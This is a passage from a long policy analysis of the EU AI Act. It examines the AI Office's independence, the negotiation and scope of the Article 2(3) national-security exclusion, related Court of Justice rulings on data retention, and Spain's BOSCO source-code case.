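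Civil-society groups had worse access for a time. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum where they sit alongside companies and academics. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* complained that without the Forum, the Office and the Board discussed many questions mainly between themselves. These included the bans, the classification of high-risk systems and the duties on fundamental rights, the parts of the Act that constrain the police most.

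The Commission faces outside pressure from the United States. Soares reported that when the Commission announced its Digital Markets Act fine on Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A New York Times investigation from September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical damage it could do.

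This kind of pressure could affect a case about state use, since American companies make many of the most capable models. An inquiry into how a European ministry uses an American model would need the developer's cooperation, and might annoy both the ministry's own government and the US government.

### Promoting AI while policing it

The Commission's founding decision also tasks the Office with supporting "the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" to promote European competitiveness and growth. The Office must also help other Commission departments use AI as a "transformative tool" in their own fields.

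Promoting AI and regulating it can support each other. Officials who fund AI projects may understand the technology better, and buyers may prefer products that somebody has checked. But the Office also publishes work on Europe's position in the industry. In one set of findings on the European Commission's website, experts urged the EU to improve its ability to access and benefit from the most advanced models. Officials who want OpenAI to keep offering its best models in Europe have some reason to be careful about fining it.

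The same concern about competitiveness shaped the Omnibus, in which the Commission proposed to delay and loosen parts of a law it enforces. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the Commission had done so without an impact assessment or adequate public consultation. Lawmakers approved the final text, so the Commission is not solely responsible for it, but an independent agency could not normally propose changes to the law it enforces.

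Critics also suspect that companies have too much influence over the Office. According to EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about an alleged conflict of interest at the Office. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU bodies and can make recommendations, but can't order the Commission to follow them.

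Lastly, the Commission uses AI itself. Since 2024 its staff have had an in-house writing and research tool, GPT@EC, built on language models from outside developers. This makes the Commission a customer in the market it supervises. A drafting assistant poses little political danger, but the Commission also proposes the laws behind the EU's border databases, and if it supervised AI there, it would be judging its own policy. The European Data Protection Supervisor addresses part of this problem by supervising the Commission's own AI systems.

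### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act offers the best test of these arguments, since the same department enforces it. A case that followed the early one against X bore more directly on political power. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 amid suspicions of a manipulated TikTok campaign, and eleven days later the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks.

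The Commission first fined a company under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million two years after opening its case. Less than three weeks later, the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had signed the AI Office's founding decision, from entering the country, accusing him of helping to censor Americans. Officials who work on such cases now know that they can face personal consequences.

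The choice of cases may also reflect political pressure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the law between May and the autumn of 2025, most of them about protecting children online. Four were proceedings against pornography sites. Few politicians will defend a pornography site that lets children in, while a case about political speech on X causes a dispute with Washington. But it is also easier to check whether a site verifies ages than to prove that a platform distorted an election, so the pattern doesn't prove that the Commission was avoiding political conflict.

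American pressure didn't stop enforcement. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter* describes an American diplomatic campaign against the Digital Services Act, and the Commission fined X after that campaign had started. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025, and Google in 2026. The most likely effect of the pressure is on the timing of enforcement and the size of fines, but outsiders can rarely measure that effect.

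The record contains much less about governments. In May 2025, about fifteen months after the deadline, the Commission took five member states to the Court of Justice for failing to appoint a supervisor under the Digital Services Act or to give it the necessary powers. In November 2026, about fifteen months after the equivalent deadline under the AI Act, Lagodinsky was still calling for proceedings against the late states. So the Commission will sue states over a missing supervisor, but it has moved more slowly under the AI Act. None of these cases required it to find out how a government was using a technology.

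### The European Data Protection Supervisor's stronger guarantees

The European Data Protection Supervisor is an example of a legally independent EU body. The EU treaties require an independent authority for data protection, and Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 sets out the detailed provisions for its independence. The AI Office has no equivalent to most of these provisions.

| | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI Office |
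|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Parliament and Council jointly, from a shortlist after a public call | Commission appoints its managers as officials |
| Term | Five years, renewable once | No fixed term in law |
| Removal | Only by the Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post | Commission can move managers to other posts |
| Instructions | May neither seek nor take them | Follows Commission hierarchy |
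| Budget | Own section of the EU budget | Part of DG CONNECT's resources |

These guarantees don't keep politics out altogether. When the supervisor's term expired in December 2024, Parliament and Council backed different candidates, and the incumbent stayed on for months while they disagreed.

They also don't ensure that an independent finding has any effect. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data about people with no established link to crime. Governments and Parliament then changed Europol's legal basis so that it could keep much of the data. The supervisor challenged this in court, but the judges held that it had no standing to bring the case. A monitor can still be useful when its order is overridden, because it can inform the public. The supervisor could publish its order and its objections, and that is how the public learned what Europol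 was storing.

Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for using a banned system and up to €750,000 for other breaches. It has no authority over national governments, so it could not simply take over monitoring their use of AI.

### What outside experts and whistleblowers add

The Scientific Panel gives the Office advice from experts whose careers don't depend on it. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and the Office organises its meetings and prepares its documents. If the panel needs information from a developer, it has to ask the Commission, which "may" send the request. The experts can put an unwelcome warning on record, and an official who ignored it could be asked to explain why, but they can't publish the warning if the Commission objects.

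Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Anyone who learns of a breach through work can report it to the authorities, and the directive can also protect a person who goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action, generally within three months. An engineer who told the AI Office that her employer was hiding a dangerous capability could therefore go to a newspaper if the Commission took no action. The protection has a gap in national security, where a monitor would need it most, because the directive leaves states responsible for that and does not override the rules on classified information.

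### The reviews due by 2031

Lawmakers left the question of the Office's status open. Article 112 requires the Commission to look at it several times:

- By 2 August 2028 it must evaluate how the Office works, whether it has enough powers and whether to upgrade it or increase its resources.
- By 2 August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement and "the possible need for a Union agency". It must repeat this report every four years.
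- By 2 August 2031 it must assess the first years of enforcement and consider an agency again.

The Commission writes all these reviews and has an interest in their outcome, since an agency would take staff and influence away from it. The Commission must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and the Board. The Act requires it to publish the 2029 report but not the 2028 evaluation of the Office, which goes to Parliament and the Council.

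As of December 2026, lawmakers had no formal proposal for a separate agency before them. Pakosta, the Estonian minister, wants a central EU authority but has not insisted that it be independent of the Commission. In a study that Uuk summarises, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface suggests a smaller change, in which the Office and the team enforcing the Digital Services Act would connect their risk assessments, now that ChatGPT falls under both that law and the AI Act.

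An agency with a narrower job would be easier to create. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna publishes research on people's rights in the member states, including research on the laws that govern intelligence services. It can't fine anyone, so the Meroni doctrine hardly affects it. A body that only gathered and published evidence about how states use AI could follow the same model and leave lawsuits and fines to the Commission. Lawmakers would still have to give it access to information that governments have reasons to withhold. The first review that must consider any kind of agency is due twenty months after the high-risk rules start to apply to the police.

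## How the national-security exclusion was negotiated and what it covers

A separate agency would have no more authority over security services than the AI Office has, unless lawmakers also changed the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the Act. The Commission's first draft excluded only military systems. Governments added national security to the exclusion during the negotiations.

### From military purposes to national security

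The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital (a paragraph of the law's explanatory preamble) tied this to the EU's common foreign and security policy. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes both passages and argues against widening the exclusion. Seven other civil-society groups endorsed the paper.

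The national-security exclusion first appeared in a draft by Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, in the second half of 2021. The draft excluded systems for "military or national security purposes". *The AI Act National Security Exception*, by the legal scholar Vogiatzoglou (2024), says the idea was older than the AI Act. In 2020 the Court of Justice limited governments' use of national security as a reason not to apply EU law. Governments responded by writing a broad exclusion, for private companies as well as public bodies, into their 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on confidential communications that never passed. The AI Act repeats that clause almost word for word.

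The later drafts appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). France took over the presidency in January 2022, redrafted Articles 8 to 85 and presented the first complete text in June. The Czech presidency then produced four more versions, the last of which explicitly excluded national security, defence and military purposes. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved that version on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the will of "a number of Member States".

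Two years later, the Investigate Europe journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) tried to establish which states had pushed hardest for the exclusion. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, they analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings and spoke to people who had taken part in the negotiations. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, which the journalists do not date, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

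These details come from leaked minutes, which outsiders cannot easily check, and other parts of the account come from unnamed sources. One of them, in the European Parliament, called the fight over the exclusion "one of the toughest" and said Parliament had lost it. The French government did not respond to the journalists before publication.

Maggiore and colleagues present France as the architect of these changes, but the official documents suggest it played a smaller role in the origin of this clause. National security had been in the draft for about a year when the French representative used the word "maintained", a natural choice for someone defending an existing text. France may well have been the clause's most determined defender, but the other governments seem to have needed little persuading, since all 27 states approved the text that same day.

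Parliament's position of June 2023 had kept the exclusion to military purposes. Its negotiators met the Council's five times, the last from 6 to 8 December 2023. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Belgian presidency told the ambassadors that negotiators had "fine tuned" Article 2(3) to match two other recent laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act, while the related recital stayed as the Council had drafted it. The presidency also explained what the Council had conceded to keep its exceptions for the police, including limits on which authorities could supervise police AI, but it mentioned no concession in return for the national-security exclusion. The Council largely got what it wanted on this point, though Parliament may have gained something elsewhere in the law in return.

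Lawmakers could have revised the clause through the AI Omnibus in 2026 but left it unchanged, as *Article 2*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, shows.

### The three parts of Article 2(3)

Under the exclusion's opening subparagraph, in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and may not affect member states' competences "concerning national security", whatever type of entity a state has entrusted with the work. This subparagraph does not contain the word "exclusively", so a government might rely on it when the narrower wording that follows does not help. For example, a market surveillance authority might ask a company for documents about a product that both the police and an intelligence service use. The Act covers the product, but the government could object that the documents would expose the service's methods and so interfere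 with the state's competence. The Act does not settle how far such an objection could go.

The next subparagraph, which contains the main exclusion, exempts an AI system from the Act "where and in so far" as somebody supplies or uses it "exclusively" for national security, defence or military purposes, even if they have modified it first. It does not mention general-purpose models, which raises a separate question about companies that supply language models to armed forces.

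The phrase "where and in so far" makes the exclusion partial. The Act can apply to one use of a system and not to another, and a system that is excluded when a company sells it can come under the Act later.

"Exclusively" should stop a government from invoking national security for a tool with mixed purposes. If an interior ministry buys one system to look for both spies and burglars, its manufacturer cannot treat the system as excluded. But the two phrases conflict when applied to use, because the ministry can separate its searches for spies from its searches for burglars, and each search for a spy then serves an exclusively national-security purpose. The word therefore restricts the makers of AI systems more than it restricts the agencies that use them.

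The phrase "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" extends the exclusion to private contractors that work for a security service. Vogiatzoglou argues that extending it to private companies in this way conflicts with the Court's 2020 judgment. The phrase also means that no organisation is exempt simply because of its type. Ireland's police force, for example, handles both state security and ordinary crime, so the Act could apply to its officers' use of AI when they look for a car thief but not when they look for a foreign agent.

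The Act normally applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. The last subparagraph exempts foreign systems whose output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, provided the systems have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU. An allied intelligence service could therefore run an AI system in its own country and send a European service a list of suspects without the Act applying. A lawyer from the centre-right EPP group in Parliament, who spoke anonymously to Maggiore and colleagues, gave the hypothetical example of France asking China for satellite pictures and buying the data.

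Under Article 2(4), the Act exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with European police only if their country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The national-security exception has no such condition. Use of AI under that exception would also be particularly hard to monitor, because the system need not be built by a European company or run on a European computer.

### When a system changes its purpose

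Recital 24 explains how the exclusion applies to systems that have more than one purpose or whose purpose changes. Recitals are not legally binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

| Purpose for which the provider supplies the system | Actual use | Effect under Recital 24 |
|---|---|---|
| National security only | National security | The Act does not apply |
| National security only | Policing, even temporarily | The Act applies, and the user must ensure compliance |
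| Both | Policing | The Act applies, and the provider must ensure compliance |
| Both | National security | The provider must still comply, but the Act does not cover this use |
| Policing only | National security | The Act does not cover this use |

The recital's opening sentence omits the word "exclusively", which appears in the article. This is probably because negotiators adjusted the article in 2023 and kept the Council's older recital. A government could cite the recital's looser wording, but the article takes precedence.

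The European Commission interpreted the exclusion in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), two days after the Act's first bans took effect. Under section 2.5.1, the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, not on who uses it. The Commission adopts the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which centres on protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. In its view, the Act covers the work of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, and all law-enforcement purposes, including protection against threats to public security.

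In the Commission's view, a national-security concern is not enough to exempt police use of AI surveillance at a demonstration, because keeping order there is police work. This conflicts with a widely repeated fear about the clause. Maggiore and colleagues wrote that police with national-security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines also provide no procedure for cases where a government describes the surveillance of a protest as national security and a supervisor disagrees.

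### Following one product from an intelligence service to the police

Suppose a company makes software that compares faces in camera footage with a database of photographs. It first sells the software only to a domestic intelligence service, which wants to identify foreign agents.

The Act imposes no duties on the company or the service. The company does not have to check the software for bias, write the technical documentation or register the system. The service can run the software live in a railway station without the approval that the Act requires of the police, although national law may require a separate approval. The Commission's guidelines contain a very similar example, in which an intelligence agency or its contractor uses live face recognition to gather intelligence.

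Neither the market surveillance authority nor the Commission receives a report. The body that oversees the intelligence service under national law may find out if it has access to the service's systems and checks them. As Vogiatzoglou explains, EU data protection law can still apply when the personal data came from a private company or the police, so a data-protection authority might also be able to ask how a company obtained the photographs it sold to the service.

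The service then lends the software to the police for a weekend. Even this temporary use brings the system within the Act, and the police become responsible for making sure it complies. The Commission expects them to check this before they run the first search.

Live use in a public place falls under the ban and its exceptions, so the police need approval for each use. The state must first pass a law permitting such use, and send the rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards.

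The rules are different if the police search recorded footage after a riot. Until December 2027, such a search falls mainly under data protection law and national rules. It then becomes a high-risk use. The police will need authorisation from a court or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, according to the Council of the EU's summary of the deal. They will not be allowed to search in an untargeted way without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

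Nobody has prepared the software for police use, and the company had no duty to produce the documents required for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, an organisation can become the provider of a system by changing the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The police would therefore probably have to document and test borrowed software that they had not built and would return on Monday. A conscientious force would refuse the loan, but a less careful one might use the software anyway.

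If the police notified nobody, the market surveillance authority would have no earlier record of the software. The loan might come to light because a defence lawyer asked at a criminal trial how the police had identified her client, or because an employee reported it.

The service could also keep the software and run searches for the police. The Act defines law enforcement to include activities on behalf of police authorities, so it would still cover a search for a suspected burglar. But the service could claim that it had searched for its own national-security reasons and then shared the result. An investigator might need the service's internal logs to disprove this, and a market surveillance authority would have trouble getting them.

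Finally, the company sells the software to both the police and the intelligence service. The company now provides a system for a purpose the Act covers, so from December 2027 the product must meet the high-risk requirements. The market surveillance authority can obtain the technical documentation and learn how accurate the software is. The authority may also learn that the company markets the software for national security, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The police have their own duties for each use, but the intelligence service still has none and can use the product in ways the Act forbids to the police.

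The AI Office has no direct role here, because face-matching software normally contains no general-purpose model. The Commission would receive the annual reports on police use of live face matching, but these would not cover the intelligence service.

### Why governments wanted the exclusion

The EU has only the powers that the treaties give it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments therefore see Article 2(3) of the AI Act as restating an existing limit. On this view, even without the exclusion, a law based largely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market could not give a market regulator authority over an intelligence service. Stating the limit avoids years of litigation and leaves security decisions with the politicians whom voters will blame if an attack succeeds.

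Recital 24 also cites the "operational needs" of national security, the most obvious of which is secrecy. The documentation of a high-risk system covers its accuracy and known weaknesses. A hostile intelligence service that learned which camera angles defeat a face-matching system could train its agents to use them. Even a database entry might reveal that a country had a certain capability. Each additional supervisor gives more people access to secrets, and several states have assigned supervision to telecoms regulators. Foreign partners might share less intelligence if they thought their methods would be recorded in a product-safety file.

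Governments can also cite other law. The recital refers to national rules on security services and, for the armed forces, to public international law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state. Intelligence services already answer to some combination of ministers, parliamentary committees, judges and specialised oversight bodies, whose members may understand intelligence work much better than a product-safety inspector.

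The same preference shaped the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty contains a similar exclusion, although it also reminds states of their international obligations. Vogiatzoglou finds this exclusion difficult to justify because the Council of Europe's human-rights convention has no general exception for national security.

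### What critics object to

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law accepts that states decide their own security policies. It responds to the treaty argument by saying that the Act instead sets basic minimum standards for products, which are meant to make systems accurate, robust and secure. An intelligence service also benefits from software that identifies the right person. This response is good on product testing but weaker on the use of live face recognition, where the Act would require a judge or an independent authority to approve the service's operations.

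The need for secrecy is a better argument for special handling than for a complete exclusion. Police also have secrets, and lawmakers protected them by keeping sensitive operational data out of the notifications police send to authorities about live face recognition. Lawmakers could have designed a more restricted version for security services, with reports to a supervisor whose staff had security clearance. Governments would presumably have resisted this, but the police rules show that information can be disclosed to a supervisor without being made public.

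Critics also object that the Act never defines national security, although it does define law enforcement. Member states have no common definition, and the Court's definition overlaps with public security, most clearly on terrorism. Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the purposes for which police may use live face recognition, with prior approval and notification, but the Court also gives terrorist activities as an example of a threat to national security. A state that wants to watch a terrorism suspect with fewer formalities therefore has a reason to give the task to its intelligence service. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law doubts that anyone can separate law-enforcement uses from national-security uses in advance, because developers will not distinguish between software for a drugs case and software for a bomb threat.

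The state decides for itself, at least at first, whether a use counts as national security. It does not need approval, and Article 2(3) does not require it to notify anyone or give written reasons. By contrast, a company that exempts its own system from the high-risk rules has to document its reasons and register the system. Because a government has no equivalent duty when it takes a system out of the Act altogether, a supervisor cannot count how often this happens.

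The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Vogiatzoglou cite Pegasus, spyware that takes over a target's phone. Its maker, NSO Group, sold it to governments to fight terrorism and serious crime, but in Poland the targets included the senator who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign. The case shows that a European government can use a security tool against its political opponents, and that the public may learn of this only when outside researchers examine the phones. It does not show that the AI Act's national-security exclusion causes abuse, because Pegasus is not a typical AI system and its misuse began before the Act existed.

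The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed a narrower clause. Any national-security exemption would have been "without prejudice" to EU law where EU law applied, and governments would have had to show that the exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate. This would have given courts more grounds for reviewing exemptions. But the proposal contained no duty to notify anyone, so it would not by itself have given a monitor much more information.

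Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exclusion will matter as much in practice as its critics fear. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry, and a company that sells to both the police and the intelligence services may not find it worth the cost to maintain a second version that does not comply with the Act. This argument is persuasive for the Act's duties on products but not for its rules on use, because an intelligence service can buy the police version and use it without following those rules.

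Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that not everything covered by an exception is allowed. National constitutions and human-rights treaties still protect fundamental rights. An intelligence service that uses face recognition to follow opposition politicians may be breaking several laws, though not the AI Act. Ekker therefore expects the exemptions to make little difference.

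He is right about the law, but a monitor loses the information that the Act would have produced. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the same journalists that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that public-sector AI often affects people who are in no position to complain or do not trust that anyone will take them seriously. Secret surveillance adds another obstacle, because people whom an intelligence service has picked out from camera footage will rarely know they have anything to take to court.

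## How courts have tested claims of national security

Before the AI Act, governments had argued in court that national security put their surveillance outside EU law. Most of these cases concerned traffic and location data, the phone and internet records that show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument where a state had made private companies store or hand over the data. Article 2(3) of the AI Act also exempts private companies that work for a security service, which critics see as conflicting with these rulings.

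### Phone and internet records

*Privacy International* (2020) concerned a secret British programme. Under a 1984 law, ministers had ordered phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies traffic and location data about their users in bulk. The programme had run for well over a decade when the public learned of it in 2015. Privacy International, a London campaign group, then sued, and the tribunal that hears complaints about the British agencies asked the Court of Justice whether EU law applied.

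The answer depended on the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The directive excludes state activities concerning "State security", but it also lets states restrict confidentiality to protect national security if this is necessary and proportionate. Britain and several other governments relied on the exclusion. The Court replied that setting conditions for national-security measures would be pointless if the directive covered none of them. It therefore read the exclusion as covering what state bodies do themselves, while orders to companies to store or hand over data stayed within EU law.

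The British orders did not meet the directive's conditions. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law does not allow a state to make companies transmit such data generally and indiscriminately, even to protect national security.

The Court decided *La Quadrature du Net* on the same day. French and Belgian laws required companies to store all their customers' traffic and location data for a year so that the authorities could consult it later. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, challenged the French rules, and Belgian bar associations were among those who challenged the Belgian ones. The Court again ruled against general storage, but it allowed a state to order it while facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or an independent administrative body must be able to review the order and issue a binding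 decision. *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020), a note from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, explains that the storage may last only as long as strictly necessary, but that the state can extend it if the threat continues.

The judgment also contains the definition of national security that the Commission later adopted for the AI Act. It covers protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. It also covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state itself, such as terrorism. The Court distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, which is a matter of public security. This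 distinction supports the Commission's view that keeping order at a demonstration is police work.

In *SpaceNet* (2022), two German companies, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged a law requiring them to store traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. These periods were much shorter than those in France or Belgium, but the Court still ruled against the law because even a few weeks of such data can reveal much about a person's private life. It also made the threat test more demanding. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, quote the requirement that "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen", which a government cannot meet by saying that terrorism is always possible.

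A few months earlier, the Court had closed another way around the rule in an Irish murder case, *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*. It held that even particularly serious crime is not a threat to national security. It also held that the police may not investigate crime using the general stores of data that companies keep for national security. If the same principle applied to AI, the intelligence service in the face-matching example could not simply pass its results to the police. But the Court has applied the principle to stored communications data, and it may not extend to borrowed software.

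Later events in France show how much the test leaves to national judges. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that France faced a serious threat and let general storage continue, provided that the government reviewed the threat regularly. The government ordered companies to store the data for a year and renewed the order in later years. The orders followed the Court's conditions, but the renewals made a measure that the Court had described as temporary close to permanent.

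### What falls outside the term

*Commission v Poland* (2023) concerned a Polish law of December 2019 that required judges to declare their membership of associations and any past membership of political parties. The authorities published the declarations online. One question was whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applied to rules on how a state organises its courts. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, a phrase that governments can read broadly.

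The Court read the exclusion narrowly, as covering only activities that are meant to safeguard national security or that belong in the same category. An activity does not qualify merely because only a state can carry it out, and organising the courts falls outside the exclusion. Publishing the judges' affiliations breached EU law. This ruling may be the most useful one for a monitor concerned with political power, because a government that wants to control its judges could easily describe the matter as essential to the state.

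Vogiatzoglou cites *Commission v Poland* for the rule that courts must interpret security exceptions strictly, but she appears to mean an older case, from April 2020. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had refused to take in asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, and Poland and Hungary cited internal security. The Court held that a government that wants to depart from EU law on this ground must prove that doing so is necessary.

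### Whether Article 2(3) conflicts with these rulings

Vogiatzoglou writes that Article 2(3) of the AI Act "arguably" conflicts with the Court's 2020 case law. As she reads those rulings, the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity, and EU law applies once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. Article 2(3), however, exempts systems regardless of who operates them. She treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law (the treaties and other rules of the same rank), which overrides ordinary regulations such as the AI Act. On that view, a future ruling could bring the exclusion back into line with the case law.

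One reply is that the Court was interpreting an existing directive that already regulated telecom companies. It did not say that lawmakers must regulate every company that helps an intelligence service. If lawmakers can decide the scope of a law on confidential communications, they can also give a law on AI products a narrower scope.

An older case supports this reply. In 2006 the Court held that the EU's 1995 data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfer of passenger data to the American authorities, although the airlines were private companies. The Court did not follow that judgment in 2020 because the 1995 directive had excluded processing for state security in general terms, whoever carried it out, while the ePrivacy Directive required a distinction based on who did the processing. Article 2(3) resembles the 1995 wording and is even more explicit about private companies.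 Lawmakers are bound by the Court's interpretation of the treaties, but they can change the effect of a ruling on a directive by writing the next law differently.

A challenger could try to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights instead, since it binds EU lawmakers in everything they do. But Article 2(3) only withholds one set of rules and does not authorise surveillance, so a court would have to find that the EU had a duty to provide those rules. On the existing case law, the reply looks considerably stronger than Vogiatzoglou's argument.

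The same rulings also weaken the governments' argument that the treaty required the exclusion. The Court held in 2020 that a measure is not exempt from EU law merely because it is meant to protect national security. Lawmakers could probably have required a private contractor to test and document its software. They chose not to, but they could still add that requirement without amending the treaty.

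The case law also limits what a government can call national security under Article 2(3). A court could compare a claimed purpose with the Court's definition and reject one that amounts to ordinary policing. The threat test is harder to apply to Article 2(3), because the Court uses it mainly to decide whether a state may interfere with people's privacy in a particular way, whereas the exclusion depends on a system's purpose. An intelligence service that looks for foreign agents every day still has a national-security purpose, even when it does not suspect a particular plot.

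Prabu and Wisniak want courts to apply the conditions from the telecom cases to the AI Act's exclusion, including prior judicial authorisation, time limits and a genuine threat. But they list as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI. Vogiatzoglou points out that a threat can change from a specific danger into a general risk, and that nobody can design a product to account for that change before selling it. These conditions would therefore work better for decisions to use a system than for decisions to sell one.

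### What data protection law and the Charter would still cover

If the reply is right, other EU law still applies to some excluded AI systems, because the AI Act does not affect data protection law or the ePrivacy Directive. If a government ordered phone companies to run software that searched their customers' records for suspicious patterns, it could rely on Article 2(3) to keep the software outside the AI Act, but the order would still have to meet the conditions in the Court's 2020 rulings. Likewise, a company that gathered photographs from the internet and sold them to an intelligence service would need a legal basis under the GDPR for both activities.

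Vogiatzoglou would apply EU data protection law whenever the personal data came from a private company or the police. That may be too broad. The Court said in *La Quadrature du Net* that the ePrivacy Directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on companies. EU law covers a company's decision to hand over a database, but it is less clear that the law covers everything an intelligence service later does with its copy.

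The Charter is similarly limited, because it binds member states only when they implement EU law. It protects phone customers in the example above because the ePrivacy Directive applies to the order. If an intelligence service runs its own software on footage from its own cameras, the Charter probably does not apply. The people in the footage would have to rely on the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

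Data protection law also gives regulators different information from the AI Act. A data-protection authority can ask a company why it holds someone's photograph and who received it. But data protection law does not generally require the software's manufacturer to measure how often the software confuses two people and keep the results for a regulator, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The authority might therefore discover a secret database and still not know how many people the software had wrongly identified.

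### BOSCO and the source code of a welfare programme

In Spain, a dispute over an electricity discount led to a detailed judgment on when a government can keep software secret for security reasons. A government application called BOSCO decides who qualifies for the discount, which was 35% for vulnerable households and 50% for the poorest under the rules described in the judgment. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against government databases and shows the supplier a green or red flag. The supplier must follow the result but isn't given the reasons for it.

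Civio, a Spanish non-profit that scrutinises public institutions, said BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. On 17 September 2018, Civio requested BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry responsible for energy did not answer, which counted as a refusal, and Civio complained to Spain's transparency council.

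The government's reasons changed as the case went on. The table follows the account in the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo), *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*.

| Stage | Main grounds for withholding the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency council, 2019 | National security, public security, intellectual property, personal data | Council rejected both security grounds but withheld the code as intellectual property |
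| Central administrative court, 2021 | Public security, intellectual property, state inspection work, economic policy, confidential decision-making | Court upheld the refusal |
| National High Court, 2024 | The same grounds | Court upheld the refusal |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | Public security, intellectual property | Civio won access to the code |

The transparency council rejected the government's national-security justification because the ministry had barely explained why national security was relevant. Prabu and Wisniak mistakenly attribute this rejection to the Supreme Court, which ruled six years later. Before the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers argued public security instead. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), published when the group filed its appeal, presented intellectual property as the government's excuse.

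The public-security argument was at least serious. The unit that ran BOSCO warned that attackers could study the code, find an unknown flaw and use it to reach other databases, which held information on people's income and disabilities and on whether they were victims of gender-based violence. The National Cryptologic Centre, which is part of Spain's intelligence service, added that publishing source code worsens the vulnerabilities of any application. The National High Court had concluded that keeping the code secret was itself a safeguard, according to the order in which the Tribunal Supremo (2024) agreed to hear the appeal.

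Spain's Supreme Court could not reopen the finding that the risk existed, but it held that the lower courts had failed to weigh the risk against the public's interest in the code. The country's transparency law requires any restriction to be justified and proportionate in the particular case. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to all software, so if it were enough, no citizen could ever obtain source code and public security would become an absolute exception. The code also contained no personal data about applicants.

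The judges added that disclosure can improve security. Officials have a reason to write safer code if they expect others to read it, and outside experts may find flaws early. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

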